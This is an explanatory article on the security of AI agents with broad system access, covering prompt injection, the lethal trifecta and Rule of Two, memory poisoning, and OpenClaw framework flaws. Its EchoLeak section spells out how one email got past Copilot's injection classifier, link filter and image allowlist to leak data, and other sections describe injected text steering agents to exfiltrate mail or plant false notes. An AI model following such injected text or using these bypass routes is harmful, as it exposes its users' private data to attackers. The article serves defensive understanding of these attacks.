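# Security of AI agent tools with broad system access: prompt injection, attack surface and whether the flaws diminish as the ecosystem matures

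## How an AI agent acts on a computer

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by repeatedly choosing an action and using the result to choose the next one. While a chatbot can explain how to correct a formula in a spreadsheet, an agent can open the spreadsheet, correct the formula, save the file and email it to a colleague. The model only produces text. The software around it, called the agent framework (some developers call it a harness), assembles the model's input, carries out the actions it requests and enforces permissions. The term "AI agent" has no settled definition, but *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, offers a similar working definition: a system that uses external tools to pursue a goal for its user.

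Claude Code, described in Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, is a programming assistant that runs in a terminal, the window where people type commands. It can also help with anything else that can be done from the command line. Codex is OpenAI's family of software agents, and its command-line version writes and edits code on the user's own machine. OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own devices with a model of their choice. They instruct it through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram.

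### The agent loop

All three products work in the same cycle. OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin (2026) describes it for Codex in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, and the steps in Anthropic's *Agent loop* are nearly identical.

The framework first fills the context window, which is all the text the model can use when choosing its next output. In Codex, this text is a list of items, with a system message from OpenAI's server, definitions of the available tools and a set of base instructions near the top. Codex then adds a description of which folders the agent may write to and whether it may use the network, any standing instructions the user has saved, and a note of the current folder. The user's request comes after these. Messages have a role label (system, developer, user or assistant, from highest to lowest priority) that indicates how much weight their content should have.

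The model then produces either a message for the user or a tool call. A tool call is a structured request that gives the name of a tool and the values it needs. In Bolin's walk-through, the model names the shell tool and supplies a one-line command that prints a project's introductory file. Nothing happens on the computer until the framework runs the request, and the framework can check the request against its rules first. In Claude Code, users can list tools that run without asking and tools that never run, and choose a permission mode for the rest. A refusal goes back to the model in place of the tool's result, and the model typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.

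This check stops much more in some agents than in others. Claude Code's manual mode asks the user before file edits and shell commands. OpenClaw, in its default setup for a single trusted operator, runs commands without asking. The project's *Security trust model* describes this as intentional.

If the call passes, the framework executes it, appends the output to the text already in the window and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model replies without a tool call. Given a request to fix the failing tests in a file, Claude Code might make four passes through the loop, in which it runs the tests and finds three failures, reads the two relevant files, edits one and reruns the tests, and reports that they pass. Longer tasks can take hundreds of tool calls.

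The text sent to the model grows with each step. Each new prompt in Codex normally begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so a web page that the agent opened at the third step is still in the prompt at the thirtieth. When the context window fills up, the framework replaces older material with a summary. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost, so someone who types "do not email anyone" at the start of a long session cannot count on the model still having that instruction at the end. Anthropic advises users to keep lasting rules in a file that the framework supplies again with every request.

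The model receives the user's request, the framework's instructions and the output of its tools as text in a single context window. This makes prompt injection possible, an attack in which the model follows text written by an attacker as if it were an instruction from its user or developer.

### What the agent can reach

A program normally runs with the rights of the person who starts it, so an AI agent can open, change and delete whatever its user can unless something restricts its access. The agent's actions fall into four overlapping kinds.

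**Files.** Claude Code starts with access to the folder where the user launches it and needs permission to go further. OpenClaw also has a home folder, but by default it can reach files elsewhere on the machine by giving their full path. The user can restrict this by turning on a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, processes and network addresses a program can reach. On an ordinary laptop, the files outside the home folder include tax returns, family photographs, and the files where other programs keep their passwords and access keys.

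**Code and the shell.** The shell is the program that runs typed commands. It gives the widest access of the four because a command can do much of what the other three do: copy a file, download a page, contact an online service. In Anthropic's words, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." An agent can also use the shell to install software that gives it new abilities. The journalist Deni Ellis Béchard, who tried the assistant for Scientific American's *OpenClaw*, forwarded it some voice memos he needed transcribed. The agent downloaded transcription software from GitHub, a public site for sharing code, installed it and saved the transcripts to his desktop.

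**The browser.** After a user logs in to a website, the browser stores a token that the site uses to recognise them on later visits. An agent that drives the user's everyday browser is therefore already logged in to their webmail, shopping accounts and perhaps their bank. OpenClaw's *Browser control risks* recommends a separate browser profile for the agent, and warns that an agent attached to an existing Chrome session can act as the user wherever that profile has access.

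**Programming interfaces** let one program send requests to another without a screen in between. An agent can use them to search a mailbox, add a calendar entry or change a customer's record. Many agents now make these connections through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to outside tools and data. The key or token that the user provides limits what the agent can do through the interface. For example, a token may permit only reading mail, or it may also permit sending and deleting it.

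The framework's own protections can be weaker for outside services. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex provides, and tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits. Mistakes in outside services are also harder to undo. Claude Code saves a copy of a file before editing it and can restore the old version, but it can't restore a remote database or take back a sent message in this way.

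### Memory and messages

Many frameworks give agents persistent memory so that they don't forget everything between tasks. The mechanism is often simple. OpenClaw stores memory in text files on disk, one for each day's notes and one for long-term notes, which stay until someone deletes them. Before it condenses a long conversation, the framework silently prompts the model to save anything worth keeping. Claude Code also saves notes as it works, and loads up to the first 200 lines of them at the start of each session. What an agent reads in one session can therefore affect what it does in later ones. The Frontier Model Forum warns that once corrupt information enters the memory, the agent can keep acting on it long after the original source is gone.

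Messaging channels let more people address an agent directly. OpenClaw's developers say that everyone who can message an agent with tools shares the authority its owner gave it. Most of its chat channels therefore reply to an unknown sender with a pairing code and do not process the message, according to OpenClaw's *Security*. By default, an agent with the message tool can also send messages to conversations and chat services other than the one the request came from. Such defaults can change between versions. In September 2026, InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) reported a major update that changed the product's memory, plugins and security features, among other things.

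### Attack surface, trust boundaries and least privilege

The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a system's *attack surface* as the set of points on its boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. For an agent, that includes every source of text it reads, as well as the network ports and login pages that any server has.

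A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parties with different rights and therefore need to be checked. A bank's login page is one, because anyone can type into it and the software behind it can move money. An agent has a trust boundary wherever outside text enters the context window, and another where the model passes a tool call to the framework. The second is much easier to guard, because the framework can compare a tool call with a fixed list, while no fixed list can separate the harmful sentences in an email from the harmless ones.

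The classic advice for limiting damage is least privilege, which means that every program and user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. The computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set it down in 1975, and *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles* lists it among their eight design principles. It is fairly simple to apply to a payroll program, which keeps needing the same database, but harder to apply to an agent, whose needs depend on the next request. One answer is to grant each permission when a task requires it and revoke it straight afterwards. The Frontier Model Forum counts this among the open research questions because it fits badly with recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar every day from the inbox, which are a main reason for having an agent.

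A vulnerability, to paraphrase NIST's definition, is a weakness in a system, its procedures or its controls that someone could exploit. *Common Cybersecurity Terminology* (2020), a glossary from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, defines an attack as an attempt to gain unauthorised access or to compromise a system's integrity, availability or confidentiality. Risk, as in NIST's definition, combines how likely a harmful event is with how bad it would be. For example, a bug in a program that opens PDF files is a vulnerability, and an email carrying a PDF built to trigger the bug is an attack. The risk depends on how often such emails arrive and on what the program can access when an attack succeeds.

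Risk and the number of known vulnerabilities can therefore move in opposite directions, because risk also depends on how well developers confine what each vulnerability exposes and how much access users give their agents. The number also depends on what each organization counts as a vulnerability. OpenClaw's maintainers act on a report of prompt injection only if it also shows a way around a policy, a login check or a sandbox, while NIST's definition is broad enough to include a model's susceptibility to prompt injection by itself.

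### The invoice assistant

A bookkeeper at a small firm might use an assistant that has access to her email account, a shared folder of invoices and the web, and that keeps notes from one task to the next. It cannot run shell commands or make payments. One afternoon she asks it to summarise that day's invoices.

The bookkeeper wrote this request, but the agent can also encounter instructions from other people while carrying it out. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* explains that these can arrive in the emails, attachments, documents and web pages an agent reads, even when only its owner can message it. This request involves many such sources.

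| Text the assistant reads | Who could have written it |
|---|---|
| Framework instructions and tool descriptions | The framework's developers, and the makers of any added tool |
| The request | The bookkeeper, or anyone who has got into her account |
| Saved notes from earlier tasks | The assistant, drawing on whatever it read at the time |
| Today's emails, including subject lines and sender names | Anyone who knows or guesses the address |
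| Attached invoices, including text too small or pale for a person to notice | A supplier, someone posing as a supplier, or someone who has broken into a supplier's mailbox |
| Files in the shared folder, and their names | The bookkeeper, her colleagues, or an outsider whose attachment somebody saved there |
| Search results and web pages | The site's owner, an advertiser, or anyone who can post a comment |
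| Error messages and other tool results | The service that returned them, sometimes repeating an outsider's words |

The actions open to the assistant go well beyond the ones that the summary calls for.

| Access | What the summary needs | What the same access also allows |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Search for and read today's messages | Read years of old mail; send, reply, forward and delete |
| Invoice folder | List and open today's files | Open every other invoice; edit, rename or delete files, or change a bank account number |
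| Web | Look up a supplier or an exchange rate | Submit forms, download files, or request a web address that has private data written into it |
| Notes | Perhaps nothing | Save a false "fact" for later tasks |
| Reply to the bookkeeper | Give the summary | Give a wrong total or a wrong account number, which she may then pay |

The web row includes a case of exfiltration, the sending of private data out to an attacker. An agent can do this without sending an email or uploading a file, by requesting a web address that contains the data, because whoever runs the site receives the address. The harm in the last row requires no special access. An assistant that can only read and report can still cost the firm money if someone acts on a false report.

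The assistant doesn't need most of the right-hand column this afternoon, since it can complete this request without the power to send or delete mail. But tomorrow the bookkeeper may want it to ask a supplier about a wrong total, which requires sending mail. The middle column is harder to trim even today. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that an email agent could process messages from trusted senders only, but acknowledges that such restrictions may make agents less usable. That rule would leave a new supplier's first invoice out of the summary, because the sender isn't yet trusted.

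The security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly sees this conflict as part of the product. He told the Register, in a remark that Scientific American repeated, that agents need to read files, use credentials and run commands, and that "the value proposition requires punching holes through every boundary we spent decades building." A more hopeful view is that early agents have far more access than they use, and that developers will learn to remove the excess. In both views, the access that makes an agent useful also exposes it to attack, but they differ on whether developers can reduce that exposure while keeping the agent useful.

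## Prompt injection: how text an agent reads can redirect it

Researchers found prompt injection before there were many agents to attack. The security company Preamble privately reported it to OpenAI in May 2022 as "command injection", according to *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026). The flaw became public that September, when the data scientist Riley Goodside posted experiments with GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. He told the model to translate a sentence from English into French, but the sentence was an instruction to ignore that request and print something else. GPT-3 printed the other text, even when Goodside added a warning that the sentence might contain tricks.

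The programmer Simon Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" the next day in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). Developers were already building products by joining their own instructions to whatever a customer typed, so customers could give the model instructions too. Three days after his post, a recruitment start-up released a Twitter bot that answered posts about remote work. People soon got it to repeat its own instructions and threaten to overthrow the president.

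In these early cases the attacker wrote to the model directly. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) described indirect prompt injection, the form that matters most for agents, in which the attacker puts text where the model will find it while working for somebody else. The text can sit on a web page that a search will return, in an email to the victim or in a comment inside a software package. The researchers tested the attack on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which could read the page open in the user's browser. Text in a part of the page that browsers do not display was enough to steer its answers. Bing Chat ended the conversation when a user typed certain forbidden prompts, but followed the same prompts when they came from a page.

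Greshake and colleagues also found that an attacker only needs to state a goal. In one test, the planted text told Bing Chat to get the user's real name without raising suspicion. A researcher playing the user asked about the weather. The chatbot answered, then asked questions that nobody had scripted. It asked whether he had plans for the next day, learned that he was a journalist and then asked whether he wrote under a pen name. In another test, a mock email assistant built on GPT-4 read a hostile message, opened the user's address book and forwarded the message to the contacts in it, as a computer worm would. Other harms they list include fraud, false summaries and making the assistant useless to its owner.

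Willison distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which a user talks a model into producing something its maker forbids, such as a recipe for napalm. He complains that developers who confuse the two dismiss prompt injection as an embarrassment for the model vendor, when it puts their own customers' data at risk.

### Why labels do not stop it

The role labels on messages in the context window protect against prompt injection only to the extent that the model has learned in training to give more weight to text under some labels than under others. An attacker usually has no control over the labels. If he sends an email, the framework will mark it as tool output whatever he writes in it. But the model receives labels and messages together as a single sequence of tokens, the short pieces of text it works with, and no other part of the system makes it treat text differently according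 to its label. By contrast, when an operating system denies a program access to a file, the program cannot open the file however it words the request.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how weak this habit is. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role labels and recorded the model's internal activity. They then trained a probe on these recordings, a simple classifier that estimates which role the model is assigning to a piece of text. Because the passages were the same under every label, the probe could learn only the effect of the label. Next, they gave the models text that sounded like a user but was labelled as tool output. If the label alone determined the role, the probe would have classed this text as tool output with a probability near 100%. The probability was between 9% and 20%, and the probe classed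 most of the text as the user's.

This confusion also predicted which attacks would work. Ye and colleagues ran 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out private data and sorted them by how strongly the probe misclassified the injected text as a more trusted role. The attack succeeded in 2% of the attempts with the least confusion and 70% of those with the most. This is a correlation, but they also tested the cause in a related attack. They had another model reword the hostile text to keep its argument but remove the style it imitated, and the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

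A model can resist an injection because it recognises where the text came from, or because the text resembles attacks from its training. Ye and colleagues argue that current models rely mostly on resemblance, which helps little against an attack with new wording. In one of their experiments, an agent with shell access had to summarise a web page containing a fake user command to upload a file of secrets. This standard attack worked at most 2% of the time on every model but one. When the researchers disguised the same command better, it worked 56% to 70% of the time. The experiment used OpenAI models from 2025, and the company has newer ones. Even for those, a low success rate against familiar attacks does not show that a model can recognise where a command came from.

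### SQL injection and the confused deputy

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an attack on databases. SQL is the language programs use to send requests to a database. A careless website might paste a visitor's username directly into an SQL command. A visitor who types SQL instead of a name can then add their own command, such as one that deletes the customer table.

Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection with a parameterised query. The program sends the database a command containing a placeholder and supplies a visitor's username separately. The database fixes the command's meaning before it processes the username, so it treats whatever the visitor types only as a name.

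Willison hoped for something similar for language models, with one input for instructions and another for data. Four days after naming the attack, he wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), "I have no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection!" One OpenAI model of the time already had separate fields for instructions and input, but commands in the input field still worked. By April 2023 he thought such a separation would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on the current kind of model.

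The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reached a similar view in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C, its technical director for platforms research. The post argues that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection has become dangerous because it leads developers to expect that the flaw can be eliminated. Databases treat commands and data differently, so engineers can enforce the separation, but a language model only predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. Defences that mark some text as data, or train the model to prioritise instructions, try to impose a distinction that the underlying technology lacks.

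His alternative is to think of the model as a confused deputy, an older computer security term for a program that an attacker tricks into using rights the attacker lacks. A human equivalent would be a clerk with a key to the file room who mistakes a caller for the manager and fetches a folder for him, so the caller never needs the key.

Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy by making the program check on whose behalf each request is made. It is hard to make an agent do this. When the model calls a tool to search the mailbox, the call does not record whether the bookkeeper's request or a line in a stranger's email led to it. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable". The login is valid in both cases, but OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) says a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it has authority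 to take there.

Designers should therefore assume that some injections will succeed. He says the damage can be as bad as if the attacker had direct access to the tools. He recommends limits outside the model and repeats a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing text from some party should have only that party's privileges while it does so. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then do no more than the stranger could. He also accepts that a language model may be a poor fit for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

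David C writes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, but his argument concerns the way current models work, so someone could still invent a model that keeps instructions and data apart. In June 2026, Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the software security project OWASP, told a conference that there was still no reliable way to enforce privileges between the parts of a model's input (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

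### From a hostile email to a harmful action

Suppose an attacker wants to steal confidential correspondence from the bookkeeper who owns the invoice assistant. He emails her firm an invoice that includes a paragraph in very small, pale type. He words the paragraph as routine office procedure and gives a reason why the invoice can't be processed until certain older messages are sent to a particular address. The email has no effect while it sits in the inbox.

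In the afternoon the bookkeeper asks for her summary. The assistant searches for the day's mail and opens the attachments, and the framework adds their contents to the context window. Text extraction removes colour and size, so the pale paragraph is as legible as everything else. The model chooses its next action from everything in the window. Usually it moves on to the next invoice. If the injection works, the model instead produces a tool call to search the old mail.

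The framework checks this call against its rules and allows it, because the assistant searches mail every day. It runs the search and returns the results. The next call sends them out, either by email or inside a web address that the assistant requests, and the firm's rules permit both of these too. No program has malfunctioned, and nobody has stolen a password.

The bookkeeper may then get a perfectly good summary and have little reason to look in the sent folder. Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Will the User Ever Know?*, studied 2,087 successful injections in AgentDojo, a test environment with simulated banking, travel and office tasks. The agent's final answer mentioned the injected action in some cases and only the user's task in others. In 71% of the cases where the answer revealed the attack, the agent had stopped straight after the injected action. In 68% of the cases where it didn't,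 the agent had gone back to the user's task before answering. Lee and colleagues explain that the final answer tends to describe whatever the agent did last.

An attack success rate that sounds low by the standards of most software can still be too high when attackers are looking for the exceptions, because email costs almost nothing to send and they can try again. If each attempt had a 2% chance of success and the attempts were independent, at least one of 50 emails would succeed with probability 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Real attempts are not independent, since an email that fails once will probably fail again, so the attacker would have to vary the wording. The defender also has a chance to notice 50 strange emails.

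### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

According to *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), an agent is open to data theft if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. The invoice assistant has all three, and the theft in this example required each of them. Old mail contained most of the data worth stealing, a stranger's email carried the hostile text, and email or web access provided a way to send the data out.

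Willison lists 14 products and features in which he saw this kind of theft between April 2023 and February 2025, among them ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack, Grok and Anthropic's Claude app for iPhones. The vendors fixed almost all of them quickly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. Those fixes don't help people who assemble an agent from separate tools, because no single vendor sees the combination. The same combination can even occur within one tool. GitHub's connector for agents could read both the user's private code and public bug reports, which anyone can write, and it could publish proposed changes where others could see them.

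Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta and widens it. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of the following properties in one session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

"Change state" means altering anything that lasts, such as a file, a booking or a customer's record. An agent that needs all three should not act alone, and Meta asks for human approval or another reliable check. Meta's example is an email assistant much like the bookkeeper's. The choices for the invoice assistant are:

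| What the firm removes | How | Harm this prevents | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content [A] | The assistant reads mail from approved senders only | A stranger's text never reaches the model | An attacker who has broken into an approved supplier's mailbox can still write to it |
| Private data and sensitive systems [B] | The assistant works in a separate account that holds only today's invoices | Theft of old mail; damage to the firm's records | Theft of today's invoices; spam from the separate account; a false total |
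| The way out, but not the power to edit | No sending, and no web requests | Theft of data | Deletion of files; a changed account number; a false total |
| All changes and outside communication [C] | The assistant only reads and reports, or a person approves each action | Theft, deletion and alteration | A false total; an approval that the person gives without looking |

As the third row shows, an assistant with no connection to the outside can still follow a hostile email's instruction to delete the invoice folder. Meta's extra words cover this case, which Willison's trifecta leaves out. Willison acknowledged the gap in November 2025, when he welcomed Meta's rule for closing it.

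Meta's diagram had marked an agent as "safe" if it combined untrusted input with the power to change things but had no access to private data or sensitive systems ([B]). Willison objected that such an agent could still do harm. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that [B] includes any system that matters to the user, so an agent without it can change only things that don't matter, such as the contents of an isolated test environment. Meta also changed "safe" to "lower risk".

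On Ayzenberg's reading, the rule does cover the deleted folder. The invoices matter to the firm, so an assistant that can delete them has both [B] and [C], and if it also reads mail from strangers, it needs supervision. But this depends on someone correctly judging which systems matter. A developer who thinks of [B] as "secrets" could give an agent unrestricted access to a folder that contains no secrets but that the firm can't work without.

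Communication is just as hard to classify. Meta suggests, for example, letting its email assistant write freely only to trusted recipients. In *The Claws in Plain Sight*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that such a limit might miss. They gave five models a legitimate job, preparing a product offer, along with an invented customer's age, gender, income bracket and occupation. An untrusted note claimed that the offer needed these details. The models copied private details that they should have left out into the tool call in 20.8% to 75.0% of sessions, depending on the model. The only thing wrong with the call was this extra information, since the task and the tool were both genuine.

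Stricter privacy instructions reduced the disclosure rate from 66.7% at the weakest level to 26.7% at the strictest. At the strictest level, two DeepSeek models disclosed nothing, while three Claude configurations still disclosed data in 8 of 18 sessions. The samples were small, with 24 sessions per model, and no data left the test machine. The results still show that a list of approved recipients limits where an agent sends data, but not which data it sends.

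Some harms need hardly any of the three properties. Meta says its rule does not cover misinformation in a response, such as a false invoice total. Rijo reports an example from StakeBench, a set of tests for shopping agents published in June 2026. Researchers changed only one product's picture on a shop's page, and the share of runs in which the agent chose that product rose from 10% to 77%. Fogel called the trifecta and the Rule of Two "helpful heuristics" but warned that researchers had already shown attacks that work with only two of the properties.

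The rule also has drawbacks, which depend on the property removed. Accepting mail only from approved senders shuts out new suppliers, and requiring approval for every action means the bookkeeper has to be present. Meta concedes that background jobs fit the rule badly for this reason. Meta does allow an agent to change configuration partway through a task, if the change is one-way. The invoice assistant could look up exchange rates on the web before it has seen any mail, then lose its web access and its ability to send or edit for the rest of the session. A hostile web page might still corrupt the summary, but it could no longer make the assistant leak the mail.

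### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security's Aim Labs found that they could steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, by sending one email. When an employee asks Copilot a question, it searches her mailbox, files and chat history and adds relevant material to its context window. Outsiders cannot talk to Copilot, but it can retrieve emails they send to its users. The attack, which the researchers named EchoLeak, is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

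The email contained only text and could come from any address. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains that the email covered many everyday office topics, so that Copilot's search would retrieve part of it for many different questions. The hostile instructions told the model to take the most sensitive information in its context and write it into a web address. The attack had to get past four safeguards.

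Microsoft had trained a classifier to catch hostile instructions before they reached the model. The researchers worded the instructions in their email as if they were meant for the employee and never mentioned an AI, and the classifier let the email through.

Copilot had a filter that removed links to outside websites from its answers. The filter recognised the usual way of writing a link but missed a less common one. At this point, the attack worked if the employee clicked the link.

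The researchers wanted to steal data without the user clicking anything, so they had Copilot include an image, which a browser loads automatically. Microsoft's page allowed images only from certain sites. The researchers' server wasn't on the list, but a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any web address on request was. The browser contacted Teams, which then contacted the researchers' server with the stolen data in the address.

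Copilot normally shows which documents an answer draws on. The email included an instruction not to mention the email, supposedly for compliance reasons, and Copilot followed it. The employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken image.

An attacker could have obtained anything in Copilot's context at the time: the conversation so far, the emails and files it had retrieved, and the names of the user and her organization. This is less than the whole mailbox, but the attacker would have had the model pick out the most sensitive part. Ravia writes that, as far as the company knew, customers' administrators had no setting that could have prevented the attack.

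Aim Labs reported the attack privately. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) records partial fixes by April and a full one on Microsoft's servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft published the vulnerability on 11 June and said it had no evidence that anyone had used it. According to Reddy and Gujral, the company now strips uncommon links and embedded images from outside content. It also reportedly added options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some situations, which gives the assistant less information to work with.

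GCVE's catalogue entry *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists two severity scores, 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from NIST's vulnerability database. Most of the gap arises because Microsoft scored the attack as reaching beyond the vulnerable component into separately protected resources, while NIST scored it as staying within the component. Scoring systems designed for ordinary software apparently leave room for disagreement about the boundary between an assistant and the data it can read.

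The four safeguards failed for different reasons. The link filter and the list of permitted sites had ordinary gaps, which engineers can find and fix permanently. The injection filter had to judge what a text meant, and an attacker can reword a text in endless ways. Blocking the routes by which data could leave stopped this attack but did not make the model any better at distinguishing an email's content from an instruction. On the day of publication, Willison (2025) described EchoLeak as an extended version of data thefts already seen in a dozen products.

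EchoLeak also complicates the Rule of Two. Data could leave through the screen on which the employee read Copilot's answer. Copilot could not send email by itself, so a developer who looked only at its list of tools might have concluded that it had no way to communicate externally.

### Injected text in memory

The attacks described so far end with the session, because the framework starts each new session with a fresh context window. Persistent memory removes that limit. In an attack known as memory poisoning, the attacker tries to get a sentence saved in the agent's notes. If this works, the agent will read the sentence in later sessions as something it wrote itself.

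Greshake and colleagues showed in 2023 that a prompt injection can survive a reset. They gave their mock GPT-4 assistant a simple store for notes. In one session, the assistant read a hostile text that made it save part of the attack in the store. The researchers then reset it, and it behaved normally until the user asked it to recall the last conversation. It then read its notes and came under the attacker's control again. The only effect was that it talked like a pirate, which the researchers had chosen as a harmless substitute for more damaging behavior.

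The experiment was small, and its setup was safer in one respect than many current products because the user had to ask the assistant to look at its memory. Claude Code loads its notes automatically and OpenClaw prompts the model to save notes, so a poisoned note may be saved or reloaded without any action by the user.

The note that the invoice assistant saves can look routine. An email might lead it to record that a regular supplier has changed banks and has a new account number. The bookkeeper deletes the email as spam. Three weeks later she asks for the supplier's payment details, and the assistant gives her the number from its notes. By then the inbox has no hostile email for a filter to catch, and the session in which the harm occurs may have involved only her request and the firm's own files.

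Notes that carry over between sessions also weaken the Rule of Two, which counts properties within one session and treats a new session as a clean start. Through those notes, a stranger's text can enter a session that seems to contain only trusted material. To apply the rule strictly, a developer would have to treat the notes as untrusted whenever an earlier session that read outside content could write to them. For an assistant that mainly reads mail, this would include nearly all of its notes.

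Some agents, such as OpenClaw, store their memory in plain text files, so the owner can open them and delete what looks wrong. An instruction to forward the mail would be easy to notice, but the bookkeeper could detect a false account number only by checking with the supplier.

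## Ordinary software flaws in agent frameworks

Even a model that never followed an injected instruction would need software to receive messages, check who sent them, store passwords and run commands. This software can have the same bugs as any other program. In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier researchers studied models and third-party extensions but assumed the code between them was correct. They point out that a model's refusal of a dangerous request does not help if the code that reads its reply discards the refusal.

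The same bug can do more damage in an agent than in most programs, because one missing check can let a stranger reach the user's files, saved passwords and shell by sending a message.

Much of the evidence on how these bugs arise comes from OpenClaw. Its maintainers publish security advisories, which describe vulnerabilities and usually their fixes, and the project attracted many security researchers when it became popular in early 2026. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) classifies the 470 advisories filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026.

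### The parts of OpenClaw

Suwansathit and colleagues divide OpenClaw into seven components. A simple request can involve all of them, for example when the owner asks the agent over Telegram to compress a folder of photographs.

The *channel system* receives the message. It has a separate adapter for each of 15 chat services, and the Telegram adapter checks the sender against the owner's list of permitted people. The adapter passes the message to the *gateway*, a server that connects the other parts, checks their credentials and keeps track of commands awaiting approval. The gateway sends it to the *agent runtime*, which runs the loop of model calls and tool calls. The runtime builds the context window from the message, the history and notes in the *memory system*, and the instructions in any third-party *plugins and skills* the owner has installed. It sends this context to the *model provider*,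 which may be a company such as Anthropic or a program on the owner's machine.

The model replies with a tool call to compress the folder. The runtime handles some tool calls itself, such as fetching a web page, but it sends this one back through the gateway to *local execution*, a process on the owner's computer. That process checks the command against the owner's policy and runs it, inside a sandbox or directly on the machine.

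The study sorts the advisories by where the vulnerable operation happens. Its categories match the components only loosely, because some components have more than one point an attacker can reach.

| Place | What the code there does | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Connects the other parts and checks their credentials | 121 | 25.7% |
| Messaging channels | Receive messages from chat services and check the sender | 119 | 25.3% |
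| Command policy | Decides which shell commands may run | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tool dispatch | Turns tool calls into file, browser and other operations | 69 | 14.7% |
| Container boundary | Confines tools to a sandbox | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plugins and skills | Install and load third-party additions | 28 | 6.0% |
| Context window | Holds everything the model reads | 11 | 2.3% |
| Three smaller categories | Deal with the operating system, the model provider and messages between agents | 6 | 1.3% |

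The gateway and the messaging channels together account for just over half of the total. The gateway also has the most serious flaws, with 7 advisories rated critical and 47 rated high. An attacker who controls it can reach every part it connects.

Most of these are familiar types of bug, but standard tools are poor at finding them. Zhang and colleagues ran Semgrep and CodeQL, two widely used programs that scan source code for vulnerabilities, on code from 217 OpenClaw advisories. Semgrep found 21.7% of the flaws and CodeQL found 13.8%. After the researchers wrote new rules based on 229 earlier advisories, Semgrep found 66.8% and CodeQL found 75.1%. The new rules also raised many false alarms on live code, so a person would have to sort through the results. All the advisories came from one project, so the rules might work less well on another framework.

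### Identity checks that a sender can fool

Nextcloud Talk, a workplace chat service, gives each user a permanent identifier and a display name that the user can change. OpenClaw's adapter accepted either one when it checked a sender against the owner's list of permitted senders. If the owner had permitted "alice", anyone on the service could change their display name to "alice" and give the agent orders.

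The Telegram adapter had a similar flaw. Telegram users have a permanent number and can also choose a username, which they may later give up. An owner who listed a friend's username would unknowingly give the same permission to whoever claimed that name next. Of the 190 advisories in the study's February snapshot, 13 described this mistake, in the adapters for these two services and for Google Chat, Discord, iMessage and several others. Another 10 described adapters that failed to verify that an incoming message came from the chat service.

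The developers had deliberately accepted names because they are easier for owners to type. The Telegram adapter had an automated test to confirm that a message from a listed username got through. After the fix, the same test confirms that the adapter blocks the message. The fix consisted mostly of deleting code, but it would have locked out the legitimate contacts of every owner who had listed usernames, so the maintainers also wrote a tool that looks up each listed name and replaces it with the account's permanent number.

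Suwansathit and colleagues attribute the flaws to the way the adapters were built. Each developer decided alone which field to check, and a single shared check would have prevented all 13 flaws. A more resistant model would not have prevented any of them, because the stranger's message reached the model as a request from a permitted user, the kind of request the agent is supposed to carry out.

### Commands judged by their text

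An owner can restrict OpenClaw to an allowlist, a list of shell commands that may run without approval. To apply it, the framework has to work out from a command's text what the command will do. The shell then interprets that text by its own rules, which can give a different result. Between 22 and 24 February the maintainers fixed three separate ways to exploit the difference:

- The shell can join text that continues over a line break. The framework's check handled the break differently and so missed a second command concealed there.
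- Some programs bundle many small tools under one name. An owner who approved one use of such a program could also, without meaning to, approve its use to run any other command.
- The policy banned a risky option by its full name, but the program also accepted a shortened form of the name.

Suwansathit and colleagues think a longer list of banned text would not solve the problem, because Unix programs can combine in too many ways. They suggest that the framework refuse any command it can't interpret with certainty, or start permitted programs directly without a shell. Starting programs directly prevents this kind of attack, but the agent loses some abilities, such as feeding one program's output into another.

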